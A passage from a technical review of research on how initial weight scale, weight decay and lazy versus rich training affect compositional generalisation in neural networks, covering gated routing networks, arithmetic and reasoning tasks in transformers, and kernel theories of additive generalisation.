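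Small weights make this possible because they slow the fitting more than they slow the change in the kernel. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that, early in training from small weights, the relative change in the output's gradients exceeds the relative change in the loss by a factor proportional to 1/σ₀ᴸ in a network with L weight matrices. The routing network has three weight matrices, so making its initial weights ten times smaller would make this factor a thousand times larger.

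In a two-layer linear network, the time to align does not depend on the initial scale, while the wait before the loss falls grows with the logarithm of 1/σ₀². With three or more weight matrices, shrinking the initial weights lengthens both times at the same rate, so the theory does not guarantee that alignment comes first, although it did in simulations. The effect also weakens when the data are not whitened, because the kernel keeps rotating while the loss falls. This problem does not arise in the small routing dataset, whose inputs are orthogonal and equally frequent, but it does with ordinary images.

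Atanasov and colleagues did not study separate input and output domains. In the routing network, the race between pathways explains why the matrices of all the domains align with the same hidden directions. Once they align, each number has the same code in every notation, and the dot products that were close to zero become large and positive.

The strengths from the earlier reduction determine the size of each term. In a given channel, the input and output matrices have strength B₁ and the hidden matrix has strength √M B₁, where M is the number of domains. The input and output terms are then each MB₁⁴, when they apply, and the hidden term is B₁⁴. With three notations and three languages, a trained task that shares one domain with digits into Spanish contributes 3B₁⁴ + B₁⁴ = 4B₁⁴. A task that shares neither domain contributes B₁⁴. The table compares these values with those for large random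 weights and 64 hidden units, for the same number and output feature.

| Trained task | Kernel with digits into Spanish, large random weights (in units of σ₀⁴) | Kernel with digits into Spanish, shared code (in units of B₁⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits into French | ±0.25 | 4 |
| Digits into German | ±0.25 | 4 |
| English words into Spanish | ±0.25 | 4 |
| Roman numerals into Spanish | ±0.25 | 4 |
| English words into German | ±0.02 | 1 |
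| Roman numerals into French | ±0.02 | 1 |
| Total | about ±0.5 | 18 |

For a trained task such as digits into French, the corresponding totals are about 3 with large weights and exactly 18 with the shared code. Almost all of the 3 comes from the task's own examples, which an untrained task lacks. The shared code's total is 18 whether or not the task is in the training set, so the output for digits into Spanish improves at exactly the same rate as the output for digits into French.

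This calculation starts after the shared code has formed. While the code is forming, the two totals differ, and any output the network learns through private pathways does not generalise to new task combinations.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

Saxe and colleagues then built larger versions of the task from image classification datasets. They made each input domain by transforming the images and each output domain by shuffling the ten class labels. Their largest dataset came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and had 100 input domains, each with its own random pixel shuffling, and 100 output domains, for a total of 10,000 tasks. They also made two MNIST versions with 40 input and 40 output domains, or 1,600 tasks each. One used pixel shuffling and the other used rotation, with the angle rising by 4.5° from each domain to the next.

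Each input domain had its own linear encoder and each output domain its own linear decoder, connected by a shared hidden layer of 128 units. The researchers again switched on the correct encoder and decoder by hand. They trained with SGD and momentum for 1,000 passes through the data and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

The experiments multiplied the initial weights by a gain ratio of 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. The output is a product of three matrices, so each tenfold change in the gain ratio changes the initial output by a factor of 1,000 and the kernel by a factor of 10,000.

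On all three MNIST versions, the error on trained routes was reasonably low at every scale, but zero-shot generalisation appeared only at the small scales. This extends the result to real data, where the inputs are correlated and the domains differ, and to two kinds of transformation, pixel shuffling and rotation. Shuffling changes only the order of the pixels, so every domain keeps channels of the same strengths, much as in the theory. Rotation on a pixel grid can blur or crop an image, so it fits the theory less closely.

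The scale sweeps on MNIST trained each input domain with ten output domains, which covered 10% of the routes in the largest version and 25% in the others. In separate experiments, untrained routes became as accurate as trained ones only when training covered about 40% of the routes. Small weights therefore probably reduced the error on untrained routes in the scale sweeps but did not make them as accurate as trained ones.

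The CIFAR-10 version combined 40 rotations with 40 label shufflings, again making 1,600 tasks. Saxe and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on the whole of CIFAR-10, froze it, and used its first two blocks to turn each picture into 512 numbers. These numbers were the input to a gated network with 1,024 hidden units. Generalisation to untrained routes again became nearly perfect at about 40% coverage, but this experiment varied the coverage, not the initial scale. Saxe and colleagues name the dataset for three sweeps of the initial scale, all on MNIST, but not for a further sweep in the main text. The firm evidence that the scale matters on image data therefore comes from MNIST's handwritten digits.

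### Learned switches, other optimisers and other architectures

In all of these sweeps, the researchers set the switches. A network that starts with large weights and learns its switches could also fail by selecting the wrong pathway. Or it could do better than a network with fixed switches, because the switches might change even when the weights hardly move. Sandbrink and colleagues showed that a network with learned switches can find parts that several tasks share. They built three tasks, each the sum of a different pair from three underlying mappings, and their network learned both the mappings and the switches that combine them. But their networks started from small weights, so the result does not show what would happen with large ones.

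The sweeps on images used SGD with momentum, while the kernel argument assumes plain gradient descent. Adam and similar optimisers give each weight its own step size, which changes over time. Atanasov and colleagues point out that each weight's contribution to the kernel must be multiplied by that step size. They did not calculate the resulting kernel, and the totals in the table above do not apply to it. Two optimisers starting from the same weights could therefore spread a correction to other routes differently.

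The networks were also much simpler than current ones. Their layers were linear apart from the switches, and they had no attention, which transformers use to move information between positions in a text. Saxe and colleagues did train versions with leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01. These generalised well once training covered about 25% of the routes, but the researchers report only how coverage affected them, not how the initial scale did. A transformer has no separate encoder for each source and no switches set by hand, so this derivation does not show that large initial weights would fail in one or that small ones would succeed.

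## The case for limiting complexity: transformers trained from different scales

Transformers can also handle new task combinations better when they start from small weights. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to apply two arithmetic operations to a number, then tested them on pairs of operations that had not appeared together in training. The researchers argue that a network with small initial weights becomes only as complex as the data require, so it tends to learn rules rather than memorise cases. Weight decay also keeps a network simple, so it should have the same effect. The work extends the same group's 2024 paper, *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, which used a slightly different version of the task.

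### Four operations in sixteen pairs

Each input is a list of nine tokens, the units that a transformer reads. Two neighbouring tokens are letters and the rest are numbers from 20 to 100. The letter a means "add 5", b means "add 1", c means "subtract 2" and d means "subtract 8". The network must apply the two operations to the number just before the letters and ignore the other six numbers. For the input 23, a, b, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72, the correct output is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

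Four operations make 16 ordered pairs, including repeats such as (a, a). Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on 14 pairs and held out (c, d) and (d, c). Both held-out pairs subtract 10, and no trained pair does, so a network cannot succeed by reusing another pair's total. But it sees every operation in both positions during training.

The researchers ran two tests. The first put trained pairs in new inputs, with the starting number in a position where it had never been the starting number during training. The second used the held-out pairs, so it measured zero-shot generalisation. A network can fit the training data in several ways, which give different results on the two tests.

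| What the network learns | How many | Trained pairs, new inputs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to each training example | up to 900,000 | wrong | wrong |
| One total for each ordered pair | 14 | right | wrong |
| One total for each pair, ignoring order | 9 | right | wrong, but the same for (c, d) and (d, c) |
| One rule for each operation | 4 | right | right |

If complexity is the number of separate things to learn, the last solution is the simplest.

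### The initialisation rate

Zhang and colleagues set the size of the initial weights with a number called the initialisation rate, written γ (gamma). The weights of a matrix with d_in inputs start with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = d_in^(−γ),

so a larger γ means smaller weights. For a matrix with 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.30 at γ = 0.2, 0.05 at γ = 0.5 and 0.008 at γ = 0.8. The usual recipes correspond to γ = 0.5, which keeps signals at about the same size from one layer to the next.

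The exponent makes the scale depend on the layer's width. GPT-2, an early language model whose design most of these experiments borrow, normally starts with weights whose standard deviation is 0.02 at any width. For a matrix with 768 inputs, this corresponds to γ = 0.59, so the weights are already somewhat smaller than the usual recipes would make them.

### Three phases

In the main experiment, a ten-layer transformer trained on 900,000 examples for 210 passes through the data. With weight decay fixed at 0.01, its results fell into three phases as γ increased.

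- **Phase 1:** the network failed on both tests.
- **Phase 2:** it handled new inputs with trained pairs but failed on the held-out pairs.
- **Phase 3:** it passed both tests.

To study what happens inside the networks, the researchers used a smaller, two-layer transformer and chose γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to represent the three phases. The usual scale is γ = 0.5, so a network with standard initial weights did well on familiar pairs but failed on new ones.

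Within phase 2, networks with smaller initial weights usually gave the same output for (c, d) and (d, c), whether or not that output was right, while networks with larger initial weights often gave different outputs. This matches the two middle rows of the table.

The researchers then varied γ and weight decay together on a grid, averaging three runs for each setting. Networks moved towards Phase 3 as either increased. In a separate test in the 2024 paper, γ stayed at 0.5 while weight decay and learning rate varied, and accuracy on an unseen pair rose with both. Stronger weight decay can therefore substitute for smaller initial weights, at least in part.

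The 2024 version of the main task gives a sharper test of what a network has learned. The group trained one pair, written (c, d) here, on a false rule that subtracts 6 instead of 10. They held out only (d, c). For a starting number of 99, a network that has learned separate operations should answer 89 on (d, c), and one that treats both orders alike should answer 93. Networks with small initial weights tended to follow the true operations. Those with larger initial weights copied the false rule almost perfectly, and deep networks with very large initial weights did badly even on the trained pairs.

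The selection of runs weakens this result somewhat. For each random start, the group tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two possible answers. The maps therefore show which answer a network can reach at a given scale with a favourable learning rate, so a typical run might show a less clear pattern. The ten-layer model followed the same trend in four repeated runs.

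### Masking one token at a time

To find out what the two-layer transformer does with a token, Zhang and colleagues cut the attention links that carry information from that token.

They first cut off the starting number, so that the output depended mainly on the letters. In Phase 1, the outputs for different pairs of letters overlapped. In Phase 2, the outputs for each pair formed a separate cluster, and at the small-weight end of the phase the clusters for (c, d) and (d, c) merged. But a network that has learned the separate operations should also treat the two orders alike, so this test cannot tell such a network from one that has memorised totals.

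The second test can show whether a network computes an intermediate result. The researchers removed the second letter, leaving only the starting number and the first operation. If it does, inputs that share an intermediate result should produce similar outputs. For example, 30 with a, 34 with b, 37 with c and 43 with d all give 35. In Phase 3 the outputs for such inputs were similar. In Phase 2 they had little in common, even in a network that treated the two orders alike.

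Zhang and colleagues conclude that Phase 3 networks work through the operations step by step, but the attention patterns in the 2024 paper suggest that a network that had learned the separate operations applied both to the original number in parallel. Its first layer copied the starting number to the position of each letter and combined it with that letter, and its second layer merged the two results. This is enough for additions and subtractions, whose order does not matter. Neither paper tested operations whose order does matter, such as doubling a number and adding 1. The evidence therefore supports separate rules for each operation more than a general ability to carry out steps in sequence.

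### Aligned neurons and stable rank

Zhang and colleagues measured complexity in the weights. Each neuron in a layer has a list of input weights, which can be treated as a direction. When many neurons point in the same few directions, which the researchers call condensation, the layer behaves like a much smaller one. They looked for condensation in the first layer's query matrix, which helps determine where each position directs its attention. The neurons pointed in unrelated directions in Phase 1, began to cluster in Phase 2, and formed a few tight groups in Phase 3.

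They also calculated the stable rank of the same matrix. For a matrix A with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the stable rank is

R(A) = ‖A‖_F² / ‖A‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ_max².

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, divided by the square of its largest singular value. A matrix with ten equal singular values has a stable rank of 10. If one singular value is 1 and the other nine are 0.1, the stable rank is 1.09, although the ordinary rank is still 10. Stable rank therefore largely ignores weak channels, which a trained network nearly always has.

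The stable rank, averaged over three runs, fell from Phase 1 to Phase 3. Within each phase, it was roughly the same for different combinations of initial scale and weight decay, which is some of the best evidence that the two settings act through a shared mechanism.

The network's internal codes for the numbers were also more orderly in Phase 3. Plotted in two dimensions, they formed a regular pattern with steps of 3 in one direction and steps of 4 in another. These steps suit the task because the four operations differ from one another by 3, 4 or sums of 3s and 4s. The codes had no visible pattern in the other phases.

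The 2024 paper also tracked the number codes during training from small initial weights. The codes' strongest direction grew first while the others hardly changed. More directions then grew, and growth stopped once the network fitted the data. Deep linear networks learn their channels in a similar order.

Zhang and colleagues predicted from the complexity account that if small weights favour rules, exceptions to the rules should slow training. They gave between zero and six groups of pairs false totals and trained networks at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, with nine runs per setting. Networks with smaller weights took longer to train as the number of exceptions increased, while the training time of those with larger weights stayed about the same. When only (a, b) and (b, a) had a false total, the networks were slowest to learn the pairs made up of a and b, including (a, a) and (b, b).

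This is stronger evidence than the measurements of finished networks, because the researchers changed the data and predicted the effect. But the race between pathways would also produce this delay, since an exception cannot use the shared pathway and can be learned only after a private one has grown.

### Sentences, sums and images

The researchers also tried more varied tasks. One was SCAN, a dataset of written commands that a network must translate into sequences of actions. In training, the command "turn left" appeared only on its own, while other commands also appeared in longer phrases. The test used longer phrases containing "turn left". Networks with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better than networks with large initial weights and weak decay at every size of training set.

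The same was true of COGS, a task in which a network converts English sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. With 20,000 training examples, both kinds of network scored above 99% on new sentences of familiar types, but a significant gap remained between them on sentences that combined their parts in unfamiliar ways. As in Phase 2 of the arithmetic task, ordinary test accuracy did not show the difference.

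For addition, the researchers used sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 and held out every sum in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. This removed about 40,000 of the million possible sums in one block, so the network could not answer most of them by copying a nearby example. Networks with small initial weights or strong weight decay generally learned the rule well enough to answer the held-out sums, while those with large initial weights or weak decay did not answer them all correctly. The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2, which does not start from random weights.

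The image experiment used a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise. Each picture showed one object that was red or blue, a triangle or a circle, and small or large. Training covered four of the eight combinations: a small red triangle, a small blue triangle, a large red triangle and a large blue circle, so the only circle was large and blue. When asked for a small red circle, a model with the standard initial scale drew a small triangle. As the researchers reduced the scale, the output changed into a circle, and the same happened for a large red circle. The experiment changed only the initial scale, and it shows the effect outside transformers.

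In the last test, the group trained medium-sized GPT-2 models on 40 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a large public collection of text and code, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Smaller initial weights gave lower perplexity, both on code alone and on a mixture of code and Wikipedia. The small-weight model overtook the large-weight one after about 2 billion tokens on code and about 30 billion on the mixture. The group takes this difference as a sign that small weights suit reasoning better than recalling facts. That inference is weak because it rests on only two datasets, and neither tests particular unseen combinations.

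### Two-step reasoning and the low-rank bias

A related experiment from the same group involves linking separate facts. A language model may have learned that John Verdon wrote the novel *Think of a Number* and that he was born in New York City, yet fail to answer directly when asked where the novel's author was born.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, studied an artificial two-step reasoning task. One set of training examples leads from a subject A to a linking item B, and another leads from B to an answer C. The test asks for C given A and the two relations. Training contains no two-step questions, so each test question is a new combination of facts from training. GPT-2 failed completely. Lin and colleagues argue that this is because B is an output in the first set and an input in the second, and nothing in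 training connects the two. When they added examples in which the network receives B and must output B, which they call an identity bridge, the network began to answer two-step questions.

Their explanation relies on a bias towards low rank. They analysed a simplified model that adds up the vectors of its input tokens and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. The product of the matrix of token vectors and the output matrix is a single matrix W, which contains each input token's score for each possible output. Under standard conditions, long training pushes this model towards the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

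This limits the singular values of W. Suppose one channel has strength s, split between the two matrices as p × q = s. Half the sum of the squares, ½(p² + q²), is smallest when p = q = √s, where it equals s. The smallest total over all channels is therefore the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm. Keeping the nuclear norm small favours low rank, much as keeping the sum of absolute values small favours using few inputs in the four-weight model.

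A small example, much simpler than the full proof, shows how this can connect A to C. Let the rows of W stand for the inputs A and B, and the columns for the outputs B and C. Training requires a strong link from A to B, from B to itself and from B to C. Set these three links to 1, and let x be the strength of the link from A to C, which training never mentions:

W = [1, x; 1, 1].

The sum of the singular values is √(4 + (1 − x)²) for x up to 1. It falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so the solution with the smallest sum links A directly to C. Without the identity bridge, the strength y of the link from B to itself can also vary, and the sum becomes √(4 + (x − y)²). This is 2 whether x and y are both 0 or both 1, so the bias gives no reason to link A to C.

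Lin and colleagues proved that, in the simplified model with one relation per step, the network answers every two-step question correctly with the identity bridge and incorrectly without it. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) also proves, for a stylised model, that two-step reasoning requires identity bridges.

The low-rank solution is a direct association between A and C, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. It works less well when each subject has several first-step relations. With nine, a subject is associated with nine possible answers, and the association does not determine which one answers the question. In GPT-2, the simplified model and three more recent transformer designs, accuracy fell as the number of relations rose from one to nine.

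Small initial weights or strong weight decay recovered much of the lost performance. The first version of Lin, Chen and Xu's *Identity Bridge* shows the effect of each change separately. With either change, the network's internal state after reading the subject and the first relation came close to its state after reading B. This suggests the network was using the linking item instead of relying on the shortcut alone. The evidence is only suggestive, because it is a two-dimensional plot of six examples made with a method that can distort distances.

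These results make the complexity account harder to apply. The mildest low-rank bias produced a shortcut, and a stronger one produced something closer to a rule. A bias towards simplicity favours a rule only if the rule is the simplest fit to the particular training data.

Changing the data can also help. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) used a harder task with 200 entities and 20 relations, where the identity bridge alone produced no two-step generalisation. A standard transformer trained on two-step questions built from 95% of the facts failed on questions built from the other 5%. With the same architecture and weight decay, it succeeded when the training data also presented each individual fact in the position where the second step of a question occurs. Success required the two-step training questions and the new format for both groups of facts.

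### Is low complexity the cause?

Several of the group's comparisons changed both the initial scale and the weight decay, so they cannot show how much each contributed. In one comparison, on a set of artificial logic puzzles called PrOntoQA, the network with smaller initial weights had γ = 0.7 instead of 0.5, but it also had ten times as much weight decay.

| Experiment | What differed between the networks | Unseen combinations in the test? |
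|---|---|---|
| Two operations, three phases | Initial scale | Yes |
| Two operations at γ = 0.5 | Weight decay and learning rate, on a grid | Yes |
| Image diffusion | Initial scale | Yes |
| SCAN and COGS | Initial scale and weight decay together | Yes |
| Two-step reasoning | Initial scale or weight decay | Yes |
| PrOntoQA | Initial scale and weight decay together | No |
| SlimPajama | Initial scale | No |

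The arithmetic and image experiments therefore give the clearest evidence for an effect of the initial scale.

Weight decay may not limit complexity separately from the initial scale, because it shrinks the initial weights during training. AdamW, the optimiser in the arithmetic experiments, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The main experiment ran for about 92,000 steps, and its published schedule implies an average learning rate of about 0.00008. Over the whole run, weight decay therefore multiplies the part of each weight left over from initialisation by about e^(−7.4λ). With a weight decay of 0.01, 93% of that part remains, so the three phases at that setting must come mostly from the initial scale. With 0.1, 48% remains, and with 0.3, 11%.

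Strong weight decay may therefore help simply by shrinking large initial weights, eventually leaving the network much as if it had started with small ones. This could also help explain why a higher learning rate improved generalisation, because it speeds up the decay. If decay works this way, the success of both weight decay and a small initial scale is weaker evidence that limiting complexity is the common cause.

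The link between low stable rank and generalisation is a correlation. When the researchers changed the initial scale or the weight decay, both the rank and the accuracy on unseen pairs changed. Low rank could cause the network to learn the rules, the rules could require only a low rank, or both could result from learning features instead of keeping random ones. Forcing the rank down in a network with large initial weights, without changing anything else, would help separate these possibilities, but none of the group's experiments did this. The group also measured the rank of only one matrix in the first layer, while the argument concerns the complexity of the whole function.

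### Larger language models

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, applied the idea to models with up to 2.4 billion weights, again changing both settings together. In a model with 0.9 billion weights, they raised γ from 0.5 to 1 and weight decay from 0.1 to 1, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 21.8% to 40.2%. In the larger model, they again raised weight decay tenfold but raised γ only from 0.5 to 0.58, and the score rose from 52.8% to 63.8%. They kept the change in γ small because smaller initial weights had made large models unstable to train.

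They also trained models with 180 million weights at many combinations of initial scale and weight decay. With weak weight decay, the initial scale affected the final size of the weights. With a weight decay of 1, models with very different initial scales ended with weights of similar size, which is consistent with decay erasing the effect of the initial scale. Models with smaller final weights tended to have higher benchmark scores, but this is again only a correlation.

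A later study from the group, *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the initial scale by comparing γ = 0.5 with γ = 1. The smaller weights reduced the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion weights but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The researchers traced the smaller benefit in the larger model to two features of the architecture. The normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, contain a small constant. When the weights are tiny, the signals are smaller than this constant, and the layers no longer rescale them properly. Small weights also worsened the attention layers' tendency to concentrate on the first token.

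After the researchers reduced the constant and added a gate to the attention layers, small weights still helped the larger models. The 1.5-billion-weight model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 25.0%, and its GSM8K score rose from 2.7% to 7.6%. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 8.8% to 13.0%. The TriviaQA gain counts against Zhang and colleagues' concern that favouring rules may weaken a model's memory.

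Performance improved as γ increased to 1 and worsened beyond it, because each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the signal passing through, and very small weights make the corrections negligible. Low complexity was also temporary. At γ = 1, the stable rank of the weight matrices dropped steeply early in training and then climbed, whereas at γ = 0.5 it started high and declined slowly. Low rank at the end of training therefore does not mark success in these larger models as it did in the arithmetic networks. The benchmarks also do not test held-out combinations of parts that are known to appear in the training data, so the gains cannot be attributed to zero-shot generalisation.

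## The case for fixed representations: what a lazily trained network can combine

In both accounts so far, small initial weights help because training then builds a representation that new combinations can use. A lazily trained network roughly keeps the representation that its random initial weights gave it. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Samuel Lippl and Kimberly Stachenfeld use a kernel theory to show that fixed representations can generalise to new combinations for some rules but not for others, however well the network fits its training data.

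### Inputs with separate parts

The theory concerns inputs made of parts, such as an object with a colour, a shape and a size. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity between two inputs, measured by the dot product of their codes, depends only on how many parts they share. In the simplest example, every colour, shape and size has its own unit, and each object activates the units for its three parts. A small red circle then has a similarity of 2 with a small blue circle, 1 with a large blue circle and 0 with a large blue square.

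In such a code, red is no closer to orange than to blue. Lippl and Stachenfeld deliberately exclude such similarities so that a model can generalise only by recombining the parts.

Random layers preserve this structure. In a very wide network with random weights, the similarity of two inputs at any layer depends only on their similarity at the input, so pairs that start out equally similar stay equally similar. The neural tangent kernel also depends only on input similarity. The theory therefore covers both lazily trained networks and networks where only the last layer is trained, although it is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

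### Why the output is a sum

The output of a kernel machine for an input z is a weighted sum over the training examples:

f(z) = Σ aᵢ K(z, zᵢ),

where K is the similarity and training sets the coefficients aᵢ. Suppose that inputs have only a colour and a shape. K then has three possible values: κ₀ if the two inputs share nothing, κ₁ if they share one part and κ₂ if they are the same.

If the training data contain no blue square, then no training example has similarity κ₂ with one. The output is

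f(blue square) = κ₀ Σ aᵢ + (κ₁ − κ₀) Σ_blue aᵢ + (κ₁ − κ₀) Σ_square aᵢ,

where the second sum runs over the blue training examples and the third over the square ones. The first term is the same for every untrained combination, the second depends only on the colour, and the third depends only on the shape. On any new combination, the model can do nothing except add a value for the colour to a value for the shape.

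Each trained combination has an extra term that applies only to that pair. These terms let the model fit any training data, including exceptions to a rule, but a new pair has no such term.

With more parts, the same regrouping gives the general theorem:

f(z) = Σ_J f_J(z_J),

where J runs over every set of parts of z that occurs together in at least one training example. If the training data include small blue objects, blue squares and small squares but no small blue square, the model can use a value for each part and each pair, but not for the triple. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

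### Rules that are sums and rules that are not

The theorem divides rules into those that a lazily trained network could extend to new combinations and those that it couldn't. Symbolic addition, as Lippl and Stachenfeld call it, is one that it could extend. Each category stands for a hidden number, and the network must output the sum of the numbers for two categories, so one value for each category is enough.

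A rule that depends on context can also qualify. In one of their tasks, the input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the answer. The test pairs features that never occurred together in training, but every feature has occurred in both contexts. The model can therefore store the answer for each pairing of a context with a relevant feature, store zero for each pairing with an irrelevant feature, and add the two.

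A small change makes this task impossible for the additive model. Suppose that two cues both mean "use the first feature", and that some values of that feature never occur with the second cue in training. A person who realised that the cues were equivalent would know the answer for the missing pairs, but the additive model has no learned value for them.

Transitive equivalence is also impossible. The network must judge whether two items belong to the same group, and training gives it only some of the pairs. If A matches B and B matches C, it should conclude that A matches C. Let A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and hold out the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C). The output should be positive for the first two pairs and negative for the last two. But if each output is a value for the first item plus a value for the second, then

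f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

because both sides add up the same four values. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so no additive model can get all four pairs right.

Transitive ordering looks similar but is solvable. The model can judge whether A ranks above C by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other, and this difference is a sum with one term per item. Among logical rules, AND and OR are additive, but exclusive-or is not.

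### The memorisation leak

A network does not always learn an additive rule correctly, because many additive functions fit the same training data. Gradient descent on the output weights of a fixed representation finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This fit tends to put weight on every unit that helps match the training data, including units that respond only to one particular pair.

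For inputs with two parts, Lippl and Stachenfeld measure the strength of each kind of unit by its salience. The salience of a single part is

S = (κ₁ − κ₀)/(κ₂ − κ₀),

and the remainder, 1 − 2S, belongs to the pair as a whole. If each part has its own unit and nothing else is present, S is 0.5 and the pair has no salience.

They calculated the effect for symbolic addition with categories worth −4 to 4. The training set contains every pair in which at least one category belongs to a chosen group of p categories. When the values average zero, both in the group and overall, the model's output on a new pair is the true total multiplied by

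m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

The formula can also be written as pS / (pS + (1 − 2S)), which shows where the error comes from. A category outside the group occurs with p different partners, so its own units are active in all p pairs, while the units for each pair are active in only one. The model divides the learning between the category's units and the pair units in the ratio pS to 1 − 2S. The share that went to the pair units is missing on a new pair.

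| Group size p | Trained pairs (of 81) | Slope m at S = 0.4 | Output when the true total is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.89 | 6.2 |

The model has learned the right rule, but its answers on new pairs are too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The leak disappears only if S is 0.5, and it shrinks as training covers more combinations. It does not depend on whether the new totals fall inside or outside the range of the training data.

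Adding examples doesn't always have the same effect as adding combinations. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied kernel machines that must infer a linear rule from examples supplied with each question. When they added questions but kept the same training rules, the machines first handled unseen rules well, then shifted towards memorising the trained ones.

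The size of the leak depends on the architecture. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) gives the salience of the pair as about 0.15 for a random ReLU network with one hidden layer, which corresponds to S = 0.425 and a slope of 0.74 at p = 1. As these networks get deeper, the salience of the full combination approaches 1. A deep enough lazily trained network therefore acts as a lookup table and can't generalise to new combinations at all, even when the rule is a simple sum.

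### The context shortcut

The other failure occurs when part of the input predicts the answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrated this with the context task, which had two contexts and six possible values for each feature, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The held-out combinations all had a first feature from category 2 and a second feature from category 1. In the hardest version, CD-3, training omitted every such combination.

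This omission makes the context predictive of the category. In the context where the first feature determines the category, 27 of the 36 feature pairs remain in training, and 18 of them belong to category 1. In the other context, 18 of the 27 belong to category 2. A model that ignores both features and always gives the more common answer for the context is right on two thirds of the training combinations. It can memorise the remaining third with units that respond to full combinations, but the more common answer is wrong for every held-out combination.

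| Version | Feature pairs omitted per context | Training answers that context predicts | Vision networks on omitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | 1 | 51% | above chance |
| CD-2 | 4 | 56% | above chance |
| CD-3 | 9 | 67% | below chance |

On each version, a given kernel model got either all or none of the held-out combinations right. On CD-3, a model succeeded only if pairs of parts were salient enough compared with single parts. This relative salience depended on the random network's depth and nonlinearity. The models that failed put large weights on the context and on the full combination. A much wider range of models succeeded on the two easier versions.

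A shortcut can also weaken an answer without reversing it. Suppose that colour decides the answer, shape is irrelevant, and training covers red circles, red squares and blue circles. Every square in training is red, which pushes the output for a blue square away from the right answer. At S = 0.4, that output is 0.47, when it should be 1. If training covers only red and blue circles, so that shape never varies, the output is 0.67. Adding the red square makes generalisation worse here because it creates a misleading correlation between shape and the answer.

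### Tests on images

Lippl and Stachenfeld next tested whether the theory describes ordinary image networks, in which all layers are trained. They built each input by joining pictures from MNIST or CIFAR-10, one for each part. For every experiment, they randomly reassigned the picture categories to the parts so that accidental resemblances between categories would average out. On MNIST they trained convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNets as well as vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

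An additive function described the networks' outputs on new combinations well. In symbolic addition, the convolutional networks gave totals that were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts. The ResNets and vision transformers showed the same pattern with more noise.

The researchers also changed the size of the leak. Placing two digits closer together made the convolutional network's code more specific to the pair, because its filters covered both digits at once. The slope fell, but accuracy on new pictures of trained combinations did not change systematically. Larger training groups raised the slope, and adding fully connected layers to the end of the network worsened generalisation. All three architectures also used the context shortcut on CD-3.

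The predictions failed in several places:

- With a group of four categories, the slope was smaller when the test totals went beyond the trained range, although the theory says the range should not matter.
- The distance between pictures had only a slight effect on the vision transformers. Neither they nor the ResNets fitted their training data perfectly, which may have affected their results.
- The formula for m did not give the right numbers for the convolutional networks. Their tangent kernels changed substantially during training, so they were not lazy, and the theory does not strictly apply to them.

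The theory also worked less well when representations were only partly compositional. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 networks that other researchers had trained to represent the shape, size and position of simple figures separately. The similarities between the networks' representations were far from the ideal structure, and higher salience for single parts did not reduce the error. The outputs were still close to additive when averaged over many versions of the task, and none of the six types of network generalised systematically on transitive equivalence.

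The image experiments did not vary the initial scale, so they can't show that lazy networks combine parts as well as rich ones do. But they show that additive behaviour and its two failures also occur outside the lazy regime.

### Changing the training regime

In a separate experiment, Lippl and Stachenfeld compared the regimes directly by training ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They drew the initial weights with standard deviation σ√(2/1000) and treated σ = 1 as lazy and σ = 0.000001 as rich, giving standard deviations of about 0.045 and 0.000000045.

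On transitive equivalence, the lazy networks learned the training pairs and failed on the held-out ones, as the theorem implies. The rich networks got the held-out pairs right, and each of their hidden units had the same weights for equivalent items. Lippl and Stachenfeld attribute this to the bias of rich training towards a small sum of squared weights, since reusing a unit increases that sum less than adding one. If one unit is used for both (A, B) and (B, C), it also responds to (A, C).

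They also trained convolutional networks on a version with handwritten digits. These networks did not generalise when the two digits lay on top of each other, but improved as the distance between the digits grew. So rich learning didn't guarantee success even here, because the network still had to be able to represent the items separately.

The advantage of small weights varied from task to task:

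| Task | Fixed representation | Rich network |
|---|---|---|
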